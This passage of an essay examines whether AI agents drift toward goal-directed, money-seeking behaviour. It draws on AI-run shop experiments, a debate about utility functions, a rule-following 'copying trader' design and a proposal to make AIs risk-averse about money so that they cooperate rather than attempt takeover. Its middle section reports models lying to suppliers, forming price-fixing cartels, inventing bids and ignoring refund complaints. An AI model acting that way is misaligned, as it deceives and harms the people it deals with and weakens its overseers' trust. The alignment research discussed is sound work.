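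The shop did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The company used newer models, showed the shopkeeper what each item had cost, and added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thought it helped more to make the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A checklist like this can stop a shop from losing money whatever the agent's goals.

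Later experiments have given agents more money to lose. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that one shop's owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna's early mistakes included large unnecessary orders.

AutoVend and Project Vend both kept the goal of making money fixed. Neither compared an agent that could use its leftover money with one that couldn't, so neither can show whether a model would save money that nobody had asked it to make.

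### Does waste push agents towards goals?

The discounts and the pointless restocking visit both cost the agents money, which they had been told to earn. In a 2021 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that losses like these create a force towards goal-directed behaviour. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but replies that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She adds that whether an agent is consistent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

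Her example is an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user would now pay $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. These choices would be consistent if the assistant simply liked agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weights these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

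In Anthropic's shop, the pressure on the agent to change came mostly from its makers. The agent could recognise a mistake without changing the disposition that had produced it. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, it agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. GLM-5.3-Flash behaved similarly in *AutoVend*. On day 163 it tried four restocking instructions that the warehouse could not fill and corrected them, but on day 168 it tried the original four again.

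Grace does not claim to know how strong the force towards consistency is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She expects an agent that becomes more consistent to resemble its former self with fewer conflicts. This seems right, but it limits what the force can do. If an agent believed it must repay its own debts and had muddled preferences about everything else, becoming more consistent would more plausibly lead it to repay its own debts reliably than to want everyone's debts repaid.

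In the comments on the AI Impacts post, Shah replied that an argument about agents that care about things already assumes they are goal-directed. He disputed the claim that a system must care about things because it is superintelligent. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and was unsure whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

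Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that consistency could help explain how an agent moves from the first to the second, but he thought the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all was weak. If the agent with 100 credits wants tomorrow's report to be good but wastes credits, it has a reason to become more careful. If it only has a habit of stopping early, the habit doesn't frustrate any goal, so any pressure to change must come from someone else.

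The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Grace had not explained what an agent's internal preferences are. He compared utility to health points in computer games. A doctor might use such a score to decide whom to treat first, but it would be little help in building an artificial liver. The objection also applies to the table of tests, which describes how an agent spends credits but not what goes on inside it. Still, the tests can rule out some explanations before anyone has a full theory of preferences.

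Bales concluded that AI systems face pressure to behave more like expected utility maximisers, but gives further reasons why that pressure may be limited. Making preferences consistent takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and maximising expected utility exactly can require too much computation. Consistency also offers little protection against fraud or against people who know more than the system does. Anthropic's staff got free goods from the shopkeeper by asking for discounts, not by exploiting circular preferences, and one person persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. A system could therefore avoid most of the exploitation it meets in practice by checking claims and prices, without maximising expected utility.

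### A trader that copies a profit-seeker

AI safety writers have described a trading agent that could earn money without pursuing profit by every available means. Developers would first train an agent, A, whose only goal is profit. They would then train a second agent to do what A would do in the same situation if that is legal, and otherwise to make no trade. As with Shah's twitching robot, the second agent's utility function rewards only the prescribed action.

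Suppose A could earn $50 from a legal trade or $80 from an illegal one. A would choose the illegal trade, so the copy would do nothing and miss out on the $50 as well. Developers could reduce such losses by basing the copy's action on what A would choose if only legal trades were available.

The copy would guard its money and turn down money pumps whenever A would, and if its profits became worthless, it would stop trading when A would. In the tests with credits, it could therefore look just like an agent that wants money for a task, although its utility function assigns no value to money or to anything money buys. An undetectable illegal trade would reveal the difference. The copy shows that economising does not establish that an agent has a goal over outcomes, but its skill still comes from copying an agent that has one.

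The case for building such agents is partly practical. Two training runs might cost about twice as much as one, which is expensive but not impossible. Companies also have reason to prefer agents that keep to rules, since an unrestricted profit-seeker could cause them expensive trouble. Chess programs already play far better than people while considering only legal moves. The training method MONA applies a related idea by rewarding an agent for its current step and for an overseer's judgement of its action, instead of for everything that follows.

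Supporters of the idea admit several difficulties. Traders know their profit daily, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. It may also be hard to tell whether a very capable system is obeying a rule against deception. If A is dangerous enough, it could do harm before anyone copies it. Companies racing each other might not pay for the second training run, and AI systems that help design their successors might leave the rules out.

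Rules may also make an agent less competitive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but earned much less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to such tactics by Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a later competitive test, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

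These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference in earnings came from following rules. A better experiment would use one model and vary only the rules it had to follow. The results still suggest that developers who select agents by their final balance risk selecting against the restraint that the copying trader needs.

### Paying an AI that has little use for more

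Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes limiting what AI systems will do for resources by training them so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. If such a system turned out to have harmful goals, it could prefer a modest but reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

The proposed utility function for wealth *w*, in dollars, is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−α*w*),

where a higher α makes the value of extra money fall faster. In the main example α is 0.01. However rich the AI becomes, its utility stays below 1. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it almost unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects a payment of *x* dollars with a probability of 51%, and otherwise nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

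0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01*x*)) > 0.50.

This holds once *x* exceeds 100 × ln 51, or about $393 (Forethought gives $394). To an AI that discounts future money at 10% a year, that sum is worth the same as a continuing wage of about ten cents a day. If the AI is too risk-averse, however, it may prefer a small theft that is likely to succeed. With α at 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

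Forethought points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility. An AI can therefore have consistent preferences and still have little use for great wealth. A money pump would leave it worse off, since it always prefers more money to less, but the harm from losing a given sum quickly becomes trivial as its wealth grows. Losing $100 would lower its utility by 0.63 units if that were all it had, but by less than 0.0001 if it had $1,000.

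Forethought says the AI need not value money for its own sake. It could want to follow instructions, acquire knowledge or make paperclips. The proposal does assume that the AI wants something money can help with, because otherwise a wage would give it no reason to cooperate. An agent that saved tokens only out of habit would be indifferent to the offer. But the AI need not want an outcome in the narrow sense. An AI that had to repay its creditors could use the wage just as a paperclip-maker could.

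The proposal also assumes that each extra dollar does less for the AI's goals than the last. If paperclips cost *c* dollars each, and the AI values *n* of them at 1 − exp(−*kn*), then its α for money is *k*/*c*. Halving the price of paperclips would double α and halve the payment needed in the example. If the AI instead valued every paperclip equally, and could always buy more at the same price, it would not be risk-averse about money. Training an AI to be risk-averse about money therefore means shaping what it wants, or at least how much it values getting more of what it wants. Forethought expects developers to achieve only a loose approximation, and argues that a general preference for modest, likely payments over less likely takeovers would be enough.

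Critics doubt that a preference learned from small gambles would hold when the stakes were enormous. They also worry that cautious systems might accept payment only until a takeover became nearly certain to succeed. Forethought acknowledges that its method does not work on an AI that trusts its chances of a successful rebellion more than the promise of payment. A paperclip-maker with enough money for all the paperclips it cares about would also have a new use for resources if it expected an enemy to destroy those paperclips.
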